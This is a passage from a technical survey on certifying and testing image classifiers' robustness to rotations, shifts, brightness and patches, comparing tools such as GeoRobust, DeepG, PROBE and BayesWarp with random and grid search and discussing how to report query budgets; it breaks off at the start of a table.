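The lower bound relies on two assumptions. The first is that the steepest slope measured so far is at least as steep as any that matters. This may be false, because slopes between queried points can only underestimate $L$. In Wang and colleagues' runs on a ResNet50, the lower bound kept changing as the search found steeper slopes, even after the lowest lead had stopped changing. The second assumption, which they state, is that the box with the lowest measured lead contains the true minimum.

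Wang and colleagues also prove that the search converges. After $T$ rounds with $n$ parameters, the lowest lead found exceeds the true minimum by less than

$$\tilde K\,(T+1)^{-1/n},$$

where $\tilde K$ is the Lipschitz constant over the unit cube. The theorem holds for any Lipschitz-continuous classifier, but a tester who doesn't know $\tilde K$ can't tell how many rounds are enough. They note that calculating the smallest valid constant for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Even a known constant may not help much. With four parameters and $\tilde K=2$, the 150 rounds that they allow in their main benchmark guarantee only that the lowest lead found is within 0.57 of the minimum.

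GeoRobust searches efficiently and provides an informed estimate, but an image it labels "verified" is not strictly certified. The failures it finds are real regardless of the slope.

### Tests on ImageNet classifiers

Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with random sampling and grid search on a ResNet50 that classified 74% of the unaltered images correctly. They allowed rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10%.

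| Transformation | GeoRobust | Random draws | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58%, 667 queries, 2.4 s | 58%, 2,000 queries, 4.8 s | 58%, 2,000 queries, 4.7 s |
| Shifts | 57%, 1,046 queries, 3.6 s | 57%, 4,000 queries, 9.4 s | 59%, 5,000 queries, 11.9 s |
| Rotation, shifts and scale | 46%, 1,295 queries, 4.5 s | 49%, 8,000 queries, 19.1 s | 46%, 100,000 queries, 251.3 s |

With all the transformations combined, GeoRobust matched the grid's figure using about 1/77 as many queries. Random draws came within three percentage points of it, also with far fewer queries than the grid. The percentages measure slightly different things, because GeoRobust counts an image as robust if its estimated lower bound is positive, while the other methods do so if they find no failure. Where GeoRobust's figure is lower than the grid's, as it is for shifts, some of the difference may come from images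 it could not verify rather than extra failures.

The benchmark of 18 ImageNet classifiers reports the two quantities separately, for the same combination of transformations. Six of the models show the spread:

| Model | Unaltered | No failure found | Estimated lower bound positive | Queries per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 1,475 | 3.1 |
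| ResNet50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 805 | 4.8 |
| ResNet101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% | 1,291 | 5.8 |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% | 1,292 | 5.4 |
| Large ViT | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% | 1,410 | 10.4 |
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% | 1,363 | 10.5 |

For Swin, a vision transformer, the two columns differ by more than a fifth of the pictures, which GeoRobust neither broke nor verified. ResNet50's 31% is well below the 46% in the previous table, although the architecture and the transformations are the same. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is different too, so the weights or the pictures probably differed.

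Wang and colleagues conclude that models with more parameters tend to be more robust, and that adding layers helps more than widening them. The evidence is mixed. ResNet101 did better than a wider ResNet50 with about 50% more parameters, but ResNet152 did slightly worse than ResNet101. The basic BEiT model, with 65 million parameters, beat the large ViT, with 300 million, by 12 points. These models presumably also differ in training, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of size.

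### Enumeration, propagated bounds and smoothing

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, avoid the need for $L$. Their tool, VeriVis, moves each pixel to the nearest whole position, so many slightly different angles produce exactly the same picture. It works out the angles at which the picture changes and tests one from each interval between them. If none changes the prediction, the guarantee for that picture is exact, and it holds for any model, including commercial services whose internals are secret. The number of queries depends on the transformation. Brightness changes of up to 100 levels need about 200 queries, which took 5 seconds on the VGG-19 network, but rotations of up to 2° can need 95,496 and took 12 minutes. Combining that rotation with the 400 shifts they tested would take over three days per picture at the same speed. On 100,000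 ImageNet pictures, they verified MobileNet for 32% of pictures on average over four transformations that need few queries, such as mirroring, although its ordinary accuracy was 71%. They also plotted which brightness values changed the prediction for an example picture and found no obvious pattern, which is another reason not to assume that failures start at a threshold.

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply the Lipschitz argument to the pixels instead of the network. Their system, DeepG, samples some angles and fits two straight lines for each pixel, one below its sampled values and one above. It then moves the lines apart far enough to cover the angles between the samples. This step is sound because the formula for rotating and interpolating a picture is known, so DeepG can calculate an upper bound on how fast each pixel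 changes. A second program then passes all the pictures between the lines through the network, layer by layer, and calculates a lower bound on the correct label's lead. If the bound is positive, the network is guaranteed to be right at every angle. The method is slow and requires access to the network's weights. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, ran DeepG on an ordinary processor and needed 211 seconds for each handwritten digit at up to 30°, and 40 minutes for each CIFAR-10 picture at up to 10°. They report that it doesn't scale to TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

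Smoothing gives a guarantee about a classifier built from the original network, but not about the original network itself. The tester makes many randomly altered copies of a picture, has the original network label each one, and takes the most common label as the answer. A small change in the parameter can shift the votes only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the tester adds normally distributed brightness noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning label has at least a share $p$ of the votes, the answer stays the same for brightness changes smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=20$ levels and $p=90\%$, that is about 26 levels, provided that no pixel values are clipped. The tester estimates $p$ from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Rotation is harder,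 because interpolation makes two rotations in a row differ slightly from a single one. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach for a range of transformations. According to Wang and colleagues, it certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations of up to 30°. It also worked on ImageNet, where each picture took about 20 minutes, compared with about 18 seconds for a handwritten digit.

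### Faster certificates

DeepG often fails to certify a picture because its straight-line bounds are loose. The space between the lines contains many pictures that no rotation produces, and the network may get one of those wrong. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, replaced each straight line with a bent one that follows the pixel's values more closely. In a test on 50 handwritten digits with a small convolutional network, this raised the share certified for rotations of up to 10° from 20% to 48% and cut the average time from 24 minutes to 17.

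Another remedy is to split the range into short intervals and certify each one separately. Cohen and colleagues, who want to verify runway detection, made this practical with Super-DeepG. It replaces DeepG's step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. On handwritten digits, it was up to 526 times faster than DeepG while certifying the same share of images. Splitting rotations of up to 30° into 1° rather than 6° intervals raised that share from 86% to 98%.

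| Super-DeepG, 100 images each | Right when unaltered | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 59% | 18% | 3.73 |

On the handwritten digits, the certified share equals the accuracy on unaltered images, so worst-case accuracy on those 100 digits is exactly 98%. On TinyImageNet, the range is much narrower and the certified share much smaller, even with intervals of 0.02°. Cohen and colleagues did not test beyond TinyImageNet, so their results don't show whether such proofs are feasible for the full ImageNet classifiers in GeoRobust's benchmark.

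Cohen and colleagues also mention a 2025 method by Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, which relies on a Hölder condition, a more general limit on how fast a function can change. They class it as unsound, meaning it can pass an image on which the network fails.

### Certificates and failed searches

A certificate shows that the network classifies an image correctly over the whole parameter range, whereas a search that finds no failure shows this only for the values it tested. A report can hide this difference by listing the image as robust in both cases. An image without a certificate is also not necessarily a failure. On TinyImageNet, the network classified 41 of the 100 images correctly when they were unaltered, but they got no certificate. Some of them may fail at some angle, and for others the bounds may have been too loose.

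A certified share and a search result together bracket the true figure:

$$\text{certified share}\;\le\;A_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\text{share with no failure found}.$$

For TinyImageNet, worst-case accuracy on the 100 images lies between 18% and 59%, since the unaltered image is one of the allowed settings. A grid search would probably lower the upper limit, and tighter bounds could raise the lower limit.

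Even a reported counterexample needs checking. In one of Batten and colleagues' tests on sheared (slanted) handwritten digits, the straight-line bounds certified 20% of digits and produced counterexamples for the other 80%. The bent bounds certified 26%. If both tests used the same 50 digits, at least three digits had a counterexample under the straight-line bounds but were proved robust under the bent ones. Both methods are meant to be sound, so those counterexamples were presumably pictures that lie between the straight lines but can't be produced by any shear. To confirm a failure, the tester has to find an actual parameter value, transform the image with it and run the network on the result.

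### Rounding, interpolation and compression

A certificate covers only the pictures that its own transformation formula produces. VeriVis uses the nearest pixel, while GeoRobust and DeepG assume bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest pixels. Suppose a pixel has value 0, the pixel to its left has value 200, and the picture moves 0.3 of a pixel to the right. Bilinear interpolation changes the first pixel's value to 60, but the nearest-pixel rule leaves it at 0, so a proof for one method does not cover the other. Such details can matter in practice, as Michaeli and Soudry showed by applying half-pixel shifts to a network with a perfect guarantee for whole-pixel shifts.

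Rounding causes a similar problem. Bilinear interpolation produces fractions, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving a rotated picture can change every value by up to half a level. The saved picture may then lie outside the certified set. Each change is tiny, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a network could in principle be sensitive to the combined changes. With DeepG's method, a tester can restore the guarantee by widening the bounds on every pixel by half a level, but fewer images will then be certified.

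Rounding also undermines the Lipschitz argument. As the angle increases, a rounded pixel stays constant and then jumps by a whole level, so its rate of change has no finite limit. Enumeration works because of rounding, but bilinear interpolation would produce far more distinct pictures to test than the nearest-pixel rule, since each pixel can pass through many levels as the angle changes.

JPEG compression is harder to cover. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the strength of each pattern within a block, so a tiny change of angle can push one of these values across a rounding threshold and alter the whole block. Near sharp edges, pixels can change by many levels, and bounds wide enough to allow for this might certify few images. A proof about uncompressed rotations does not carry over if the camera compresses its pictures before the network sees them. The tester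 would have to include compression in the transformation and prove the result again.

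## Search-based test generation compared with random testing

Proofs are infeasible for many models, and even where they are feasible, developers need examples of a model's failures to repair it. Software engineers produce such examples with search-based test generation, in which a program repeatedly changes an image and uses the model's responses to decide what to try next. Random testing ignores these responses, and few studies measure how much using them helps.

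### The test-generation loop

The method descends from fuzz testing, in which a program feeds altered inputs to software until something breaks. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general loop, and Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, describe a version of it in their survey of 89 papers. For images, it works roughly like this:

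1. Take a seed, which is an image with a known label that the model gets right.
2. Encode a change as a list of numbers, such as an angle, two shifts and a brightness offset. Draw a first set of lists at random.
3. Apply each list to the seed, discard any result that no longer shows the labelled object, and run the model on the rest.
4. Score each result with a fitness function, a number that rises as the model gets closer to failing.
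5. Select the lists with the best scores. Make new ones from them by mutation (small random changes) or crossover (mixing the numbers of two lists).
6. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out, then return the failures without near-duplicates.

Suppose a model recognises a stop sign with a confidence of 0.95. Turning the picture by 5° lowers the confidence to 0.90, and brightening it by 40 levels lowers it to 0.60. A guided search keeps the brighter picture and tries brightness offsets near 40 with various angles. A random test draws the next angle and offset from the whole range, regardless of the first two results.

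Guided search still involves a lot of randomness. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) applies a random selection of brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness adjustments to each picture, followed by random filters. In this kind of search, feedback is mainly used to choose which of the changed pictures to keep.

### Driving images and neuron coverage

An early example, *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), tested three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images, all of which had placed highly in a public self-driving competition. It used nine transformations, including rotation, translation, brightness, fog and rain, and created the fog and rain by combining Adobe Photoshop filters.

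Their search maximises neuron coverage rather than looking directly for wrong steering. Neuron coverage is the share of the network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test picture. The idea is that a picture that activates new neurons may also produce new behaviour. The search applies two random transformations to a picture and keeps the result if coverage goes up. It then gives the successful transformations priority in further attempts on that picture.

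For one network, 7,000 pictures with one transformation each together activated 75% of the neurons, while 254 pictures from the guided search activated 88%. These picture counts are not directly comparable, because the 254 exclude all the attempts that the search rejected for not raising coverage. The guided search's pictures also combine two transformations. The comparison counts activated neurons rather than steering errors.

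Coverage may not be a good guide to errors. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) notes that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily mean better defect detection. Guo and colleagues list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem in the field.

### Checking answers without new labels

A tester who generates thousands of pictures can't ask a person for the correct answer to each one. A metamorphic relation solves this by stating how the output should change when the input changes. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the example of a tester who doesn't know $\sin(i)$ but can still check that $\sin(-i)=-\sin(i)$. For a driving network, the simplest relation is that the steering angle should stay about the same when rain falls on the same road. If the tester mirrors the picture, the angle should change sign.

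Exact equality would be too strict, since a car can safely steer along slightly different lines. Tian and colleagues therefore accept an angle $g'$ for the altered picture if

$$(g'-g^*)^2\le\lambda\cdot\mathrm{MSE},$$

where $g^*$ is the labelled angle for the original picture, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures, and the tester chooses $\lambda$. They scale angles so that 25° becomes 1. If the error of 0.06 reported for one network is on this scale, $\lambda=5$ tolerates a deviation of $\sqrt{0.3}$, or almost 14°. A smaller $\lambda$ flags more harmless deviations, and a larger one misses more real errors.

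*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) says that DeepTest's relations make manual labels unnecessary. The formula still needs the original picture's label, but the altered pictures don't have to be labelled.

The flagged pictures had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign of faulty behaviour, but the average was bound to be large because the relation flags only pictures with large errors.

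The relation can also be false, since the right steering angle may well change after a 30° rotation. Tian and colleagues therefore report failures only for transformation settings at which the network's average error stays close to its error on the original images. This filter removes many false alarms, but it can also hide serious weaknesses because it keeps only exceptions at settings the network mostly handles well. For example, a network that steers badly in all dense fog has a high average error there, so the filter would discard those failures.

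Another criticism of DeepTest, reported in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, is that its weather filters can't simulate complex weather conditions. *DeepRoad* instead generates rain and snow with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce pictures that are hard to tell from real ones.

### Genetic search during training

Gao and colleagues use the loop to train networks rather than to test them. They give the example of a traffic sign photograph that a network misclassifies after a one-degree rotation. Their tool, SENSEI, keeps a small population of altered versions of each training picture. On each pass through the training set, it trains on the version with the highest loss and starts the next round of mutations from that version. The search continues from one pass to the next, whereas worst-of-10 training draws ten new transformations each time. Gao and colleagues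 chose genetic search partly because following the gradient works poorly for transformations such as rotation.

Across 15 networks and five image collections, SENSEI raised accuracy under natural changes by 5.5% on average over the best earlier method, and by up to 11.9%. A second version skips images that the network already classifies robustly, cutting training time by a quarter on average. *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications* found a similar advantage for genetic search, which produced a more robust classifier than two random methods on an industrial collection of user-interface images.

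These results are indirect evidence about testing, because they compare trained networks, not the number of failures each search finds on a fixed network.

### PROBE and random search at the same budget

*Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) compares guided and random search on three detectors that locate screws in pictures of laptops so that a robot can remove the screws. A detector draws a box around each object, names it and gives a confidence score.

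Their tool, PROBE, adds one soft-edged patch of colour to the picture, a little like a stain or a reflection. Seven numbers describe the patch:

| Numbers | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position of the centre | inside the labelled boxes, plus a margin of 5 pixels |
| Radius | 8 to 80 pixels |
| Spread, relative to the radius | 0.15 to 0.80 |
| Change in blue, green and red | −48 to 48 levels each |

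PROBE tries to minimise three quantities at once: the detector's average confidence in its correct detections, the overlap between its boxes and the labelled ones, and the size of the change. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Size is the share of the picture affected times the strength of the change relative to the allowed maximum, so a patch that covers 2% of the picture at half the maximum strength has a size of 0.01.

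These aims conflict because a stronger patch usually does more damage. PROBE therefore uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for competing objectives. One patch dominates another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. The algorithm favours patches that no other patch dominates, especially those whose scores differ from the rest, and builds the next generation from them.

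With 40 patches per generation and 500 generations, each run takes 20,000 evaluations per picture. Ten runs on 802 pictures take about 160 million evaluations, and random search had the same budget.

| Detector, by training pictures | Pictures tested | Failing candidates, PROBE | Failing candidates, random | Size of failing patches, PROBE | Size of failing patches, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
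| Black screws only | 331 | 26.3% | 9.9% | 0.0112 | 0.0152 |
| With non-screw objects | 400 | 23.3% | 6.4% | 0.0135 | 0.0218 |
| With screw fixtures | 71 | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0039 | 0.0152 |

PROBE's final candidates failed about three to seven times as often as those from random testing, and the failing patches were smaller. A developer looking for subtle failures would therefore learn more from PROBE's results.

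Isaku and colleagues also apply a metamorphic relation to patches that cause no outright failure. They count a violation if the confidence or the box overlap changes by more than 0.05. The first detector's confidence changed that much for 17.8% of these patches, compared with about 1% for the third detector. In their example, the overlap with the correct box falls from 0.92 to 0.78, so the detector still finds the screw but places it less accurately.

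### What PROBE's failure rates measure

The 26.3% failure rate covers only the candidates left at the end of the search. Each run leaves 40 candidates per picture, so ten runs on 331 pictures left 132,400, of which 34,880 failed.

The algorithm kept these candidates because of their scores, so the failure rate depends on the search as well as the detector. One objective is to reduce the detector's confidence, which raises the rate. Another is to keep the patch small, which lowers the rate because a patch too faint to have any effect can survive if no other patch is smaller. Without the size objective, PROBE would probably report a higher failure rate for the same detector.

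A tester also cannot convert the rate into worst-case accuracy. Every picture could have had at least one failing candidate, or all candidates could have failed on 26.3% of the pictures and none on the others, so the share of pictures for which PROBE found no failure could be anywhere from zero to 73.7%. Estimating how often the robot will miss a screw would require different data, namely how often stains and reflections of each size occur in the workshop.

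The 9.9% for random search is less clear because Isaku and colleagues don't explain how they chose 40 candidates from 20,000 random draws. If they took an arbitrary 40, then 9.9% estimates the average failure rate for uniformly drawn patches, and random search would have found nearly 2,000 failures per picture on average. In that case, PROBE's main contribution would be finding milder failures, since random search already found plenty. If they kept the 40 best, both rates describe selected candidates.

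The results also depend on the pictures, and all 802 come from the detectors' training data. On 25 separate pictures, PROBE's failure rates were 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2% for the three detectors, against 24.3%, 11.8% and 0.7% for random search. PROBE's rate was less than twice that of random search for the first detector but more than 20 times as high for the third. In both sets of pictures, this ratio was largest for the detector on which random search found failures least often.

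### BayesWarp

BayesWarp, the method in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026), uses a surrogate model. This is a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the results of queries the tester hasn't made yet. BayesWarp first finds the parts of a picture that most influence the network's decision. It then lays a coarse grid over those parts and changes the pixel values by one amount per cell, blending smoothly between cells. The grid has one cell for handwritten digits, four for CIFAR-10 pictures and 16 for ImageNet pictures. The method therefore varies local pixel values, not an angle or the density of fog.

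The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried change a predicted fitness $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. At each step, BayesWarp draws 32 random candidates, runs the network on the one with the highest $\mu+\sigma$, and updates the surrogate with the result. For example, it would choose a candidate with a prediction of −0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.25 over one with −0.20 and 0.05, because the greater uncertainty outweighs the lower prediction.

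The fitness combines the network's confidence $c_t$ in a chosen wrong label with its confidence $c_o$ in the original one:

$$f=\lambda c_t-(1-\lambda)c_o,\qquad \lambda=\frac{c_t}{c_t+c_o}.$$

Duan and colleagues present $\lambda$ as an adaptive weight that gradually shifts the emphasis from weakening the original label to promoting the new one. But substituting it into the formula gives

$$f=\frac{c_t^2-c_o^2}{c_t+c_o}=c_t-c_o.$$

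The weight cancels out, and the fitness is simply the difference between the two confidences.

The BayesWarp paper compares its tool with ADAPT, SUNTest and NSGen, three tools guided by neuron activity. Each tool gets 10,000 mutations per seed, with 100 seeds from each image collection. Random search appears only in a test of BayesWarp's components, where uniform random sampling replaces the surrogate.

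| Network | Failures, best competing tool | Failures, BayesWarp | Failures, BayesWarp with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | about 1,650 | 3,829 | 191 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | about 4,090 | 5,265 | 263 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | about 4,390 | 5,604 | 280 |

In the last column, the random version's failure count is 5% of the full version's, to within rounding, on all six networks tested. This seems to settle the comparison in favour of guidance, but separate measurements on six networks would be very unlikely to give the same ratio each time, and Duan and colleagues don't explain it.

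In the handwritten-digit tests with one grid cell, there is only one number to search. If failures occupied even 0.1% of its range, 10,000 uniform draws would all miss them in fewer than one in 20,000 runs. Yet the random version found failures for only 3% to 4% of the digits, compared with 47% to 49% for the full version. Either the random version did not sample the whole range, or the full version reached images outside it, perhaps through the pixel noise it adds when progress stalls. In either case, the comparison is weak evidence about the value of guidance.

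BayesWarp and NSGen tie on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet if the tester counts pictures with at least one failure rather than total failures. Both tools found a failure for every seed, so both would put worst-case accuracy on those seeds at zero. BayesWarp found more failures per seed while activating fewer neurons (55% of ResNet18's against NSGen's 68%), which is further evidence that coverage is a weak guide to failures.

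### Four test generators compared

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) evaluates four tools on the same networks, again without a random baseline. DeepHunter changes an image's brightness, geometry and pixels, guided by neuron coverage. DeepFault increases the activity of neurons that it associates with errors. AdvGAN trains one network to disturb the inputs of another. SINVAD, introduced by Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) in *SINVAD*, searches among images that a generative model can produce, so that the tests stay realistic.

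| Tool | CIFAR-10: seeds with a failure | CIFAR-10: generated pictures that failed | ImageNet: seeds with a failure | ImageNet: generated pictures that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 72.0% | 6.0% | 34.0% | 2.3% |
| DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SINVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 100% | 100% |

DeepHunter found a failure for nearly three quarters of the CIFAR-10 seeds, but only one in 17 of its pictures failed. Quoting just one of these rates would make the tool look either strong or nearly useless. The rate per seed resembles one minus worst-of-k accuracy, because a single failed attempt is enough to count the seed as a failure. It therefore favors tools that make more attempts per seed.

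DeepHunter was also slow on large pictures, taking 1,080 seconds per ImageNet picture compared with 60 for AdvGAN. SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is an artefact, because its generative model couldn't handle pictures of that size and produced invalid ones, some of them entirely black.

The GeoRobust experiments are more useful evidence that random testing can match guided search. Random sampling matched GeoRobust's result for rotation alone, but used three times as many queries. It missed some failures when rotation was combined with shifts and scaling.

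### When guidance helps

Guidance adds little when failures are common. If 10% of the parameter range fails, 40 random draws have a 98.5% chance of finding a failure. PROBE's first generation is 40 random draws, so it would usually contain a failure before any selection took place. Later generations could still find milder or more varied failures, but the tester would already know that the model can fail on that picture.

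Guided search helps most when failures are rare, several parameters matter, and the fitness rises as the search approaches a failure. Suppose a detector fails only if each of seven parameters lies in a particular fifth of its range. Failures then occupy $0.2^7$ of the parameter space, or about one part in 78,000, and 20,000 random draws have a 23% chance of finding one. If the detector's confidence falls slightly whenever another parameter enters its failing range, a search can adjust the parameters one at a time, which takes 35 queries if it tries five values for each.

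The figure of 35 queries depends entirely on the falling confidence. If the confidence stays at 0.99 until all seven parameters are right, the search cannot rank one value above another, and its mutations are no better than random draws. The same happens with a commercial service that returns only a label. For most real models, the fitness is presumably informative for some pictures and flat for others.

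Guided search can do worse than random testing when its fitness function is misleading. In the earlier example of a narrow failing band near 7°, which misled multilevel splitting, 20,000 random draws had a 96% chance of finding the failure. A guided search that spends 90% of those queries near the ends of the range has only 2,000 left for the rest of the range, so its chance of finding the failure drops to about 28%. Reserving half of the queries for random draws would raise that chance to at least 81%.

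A tester can find out which case applies with little computation. A few hundred random draws per picture show whether failures are common, and the same draws can serve as the starting population for a later search. The tester can also check whether small mutations of the best draws score better than new random draws. If they don't, the fitness gives too little information to guide the search.

### Duplicate failures

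A guided search tends to find the same failure many times. After it reaches a failing region, mutations of the first failure often fail too, and many tools count each of them. BayesWarp is designed to continue towards the same wrong label after finding a failure. On ResNet18, it found an average of 5,265 failures, which covered 8.3 of the nine possible wrong labels. Its lead over the other tools might therefore come partly from staying longer in regions it had already found.

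A model can mistake a dog for a cat for several unrelated reasons, and counting wrong labels does not distinguish between them. Isaku and colleagues sort failures by type: missed objects, wrong labels, misplaced boxes and conflicting detections. Wrong labels were the most common failure for the first two detectors and misplaced boxes for the third, which gives a developer some idea of where to start.

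Some measures of variety capture very little. Mzoughi and colleagues measure variety by the spread in the strength of the changes, so a hundred copies of one failure at different strengths would count as varied. NSGA-II compares patches by their scores, so it may discard one of two patches that cause equal damage on different screws.

When a transformation has only a few parameters, a tester can group failures directly. If the model fails on a picture rotated by 6° and by 9°, the tester can try a few angles in between. If the model fails at all of those too, the two failures probably belong to one region. A list of regions per picture is much more useful for repairs than a raw count of failures, and it doesn't grow just because the search ran longer.

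### Invalid images

A search for failures will find invalid images that its validity check fails to reject. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, the brightness factor ranges from 1, which leaves the image unchanged, to 0, which makes it black. No detector can find a person in a black image, so a search that rewards missed detections would move towards 0 unless another rule stopped it. Setting a lower limit on brightness in advance is safer than filtering out invalid images afterwards.

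Automatic measures of realism are only partly useful. Mzoughi and colleagues found that tools that caused more failures often produced less natural pictures, as measured by visual similarity to the originals. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault had the most seeds with failures and the least natural pictures. On handwritten digits, however, AdvGAN had both the most failures and the most natural pictures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

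Duan and colleagues measured how similar each failure was to its seed using CLIP, a model that represents pictures by their content. Similarity was at least 0.8 for 71% of BayesWarp's failures, 58% of NSGen's, and a smaller share of the other two tools' failures. It was below 0.6 for 7% of BayesWarp's failures. High similarity does not guarantee that the seed's label is still right, because a few extra pixels can close the gaps in a 3 and turn it into an 8 while the two pictures still look much alike.

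For this reason, a person should check some of the failures. A random sample is enough to estimate what share of all reported failures is invalid. A claim about worst-case accuracy needs more checking, because each picture counted as failed must have at least one valid failure. If a reviewer rejects every failure found for a picture, the tester should count that picture as not yet broken.

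## Counting and reporting the search budget

A picture that a search hasn't broken may still fail at a parameter value the search never tried. Let $S_x$ be the set of values that a search tries on image $x$. Since $S_x$ is only part of the range $\Theta$,

$$A_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\theta\in S_x}\mathbf{1}\{f(T(x;\theta))=y\}\Big].$$

Accuracy under search is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a search that stops early gives a looser bound. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), a paper on pixel changes, defines the two separately. Its definition of robust accuracy takes a minimum over every allowed change, while its definition of accuracy under a given attack uses the attack's output instead.

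The looseness can differ between models, so a weak search can even rank them wrongly. Engstrom and colleagues tested two networks for handwritten digits, one of which they had trained to resist pixel noise:

| MNIST network | Gradient search, 200 steps | Worst-of-10 | Grid, 775 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Trained against pixel noise | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |

The second network looks slightly more robust to rotations and shifts under the gradient search, but it fails on nearly every digit under the grid search. Yang and colleagues saw similar gaps, with one CIFAR-10 network scoring 88.8% under gradient search and 64.3% on the grid. They call the gradient result "a very loose upper bound".

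A tester can tighten the bound by combining several searches image by image, as the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends. Suppose two searches each break 40 of 100 images, with 25 images broken by both. Each search alone gives a bound of 60%, but together they break 55 images, which lowers the bound to 45%.

### What counts as a query

A report should give both the number of queries per image and the total number of queries. A grid of 775 points on 10,000 images takes 7.75 million queries. The same total would allow a much more thorough search of only 100 images, with 77,500 queries each.

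A gradient step takes more computation than a query because it needs a backward pass through the network, to compute the gradient, as well as a forward pass. If the two passes take equally long, the 200 gradient steps of Engstrom and colleagues require as much computation as 400 queries, or 40 times as much as worst-of-10.

Restarts multiply the budget. *Consensus-based optimization* describes an earlier attack with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each and counts it as 1,000,000 queries. Reporting only the 20,000 would understate the search by a factor of 50.

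Guided searches also spend time choosing the next query. BayesWarp updates its surrogate model after every result, and a count of network queries doesn't include that work. In the rotation test described earlier, GeoRobust needed a third as many queries as random sampling but half as much time, so each of its queries took about 50% longer. Reporting time as well as queries shows this overhead, if both searches run on the same hardware.

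It is easy to forget to count the queries used for tuning. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots the success of pixel attacks against the number of queries and picks the best settings separately for each model and each point on the curve, which shows what each attack can do at its best. But a tester who tries ten settings at 20 queries each to find the one that works has used 200 queries in total.

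Stopping at the first failure saves queries. If an image fails at a fraction $p$ of settings and the tester may draw up to $k$ of them at random, the expected number of queries is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}.$$

If a tester samples settings at random and stops at the first failure, an image that fails at $p=10\%$ of settings takes about 10 queries on average when $k=775$ are allowed. An image that never fails uses all 775, so robust models take more queries to test. If 90% of a model's images fail at a tenth of the settings and the rest never fail, the average is about 87 queries per image. If only 10% of images fail this way, it is about 699. The report should therefore give both the allowance and the number of queries used. Stopping early also prevents the tester from learning each image's failure fraction.

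Some searches divide their queries unevenly among images. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that giving every image the same number of iterations is unreasonable, and gives lower priority to images that are hard to attack. This finds more failures with the same total number of queries. But the images where no failure was found may then be the ones searched least, so the tester should also report the smallest number of queries used on any of them.

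If a classifier's outputs are random, repeated queries alone will eventually produce an error. Engstrom and colleagues tried a random defence that labels several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input and returns the most common label. Each query therefore takes several network evaluations. A classifier that is right 99.5% of the time at every grid point, independently, has only a 2% chance of being right at all 775. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids this problem in its own tests by fixing the random noise for each attack. The result then describes the classifier with that noise, and the tester needs to report this.

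### Convergence checks

A tester can check how much a larger budget matters by increasing it and measuring again. Yang and colleagues did this with a grid of 7,500 transformations, combining ten horizontal shifts, ten vertical shifts and 75 angles. They tested networks trained with three methods, each of which uses the worst of ten randomly drawn transformations. One method trains only on the transformed pictures, another also trains on the originals, and the third adds a penalty when a transformation changes the network's output.

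| Grid accuracy, 775 → 7,500 points | With original pictures | Transformed pictures only | With penalty |
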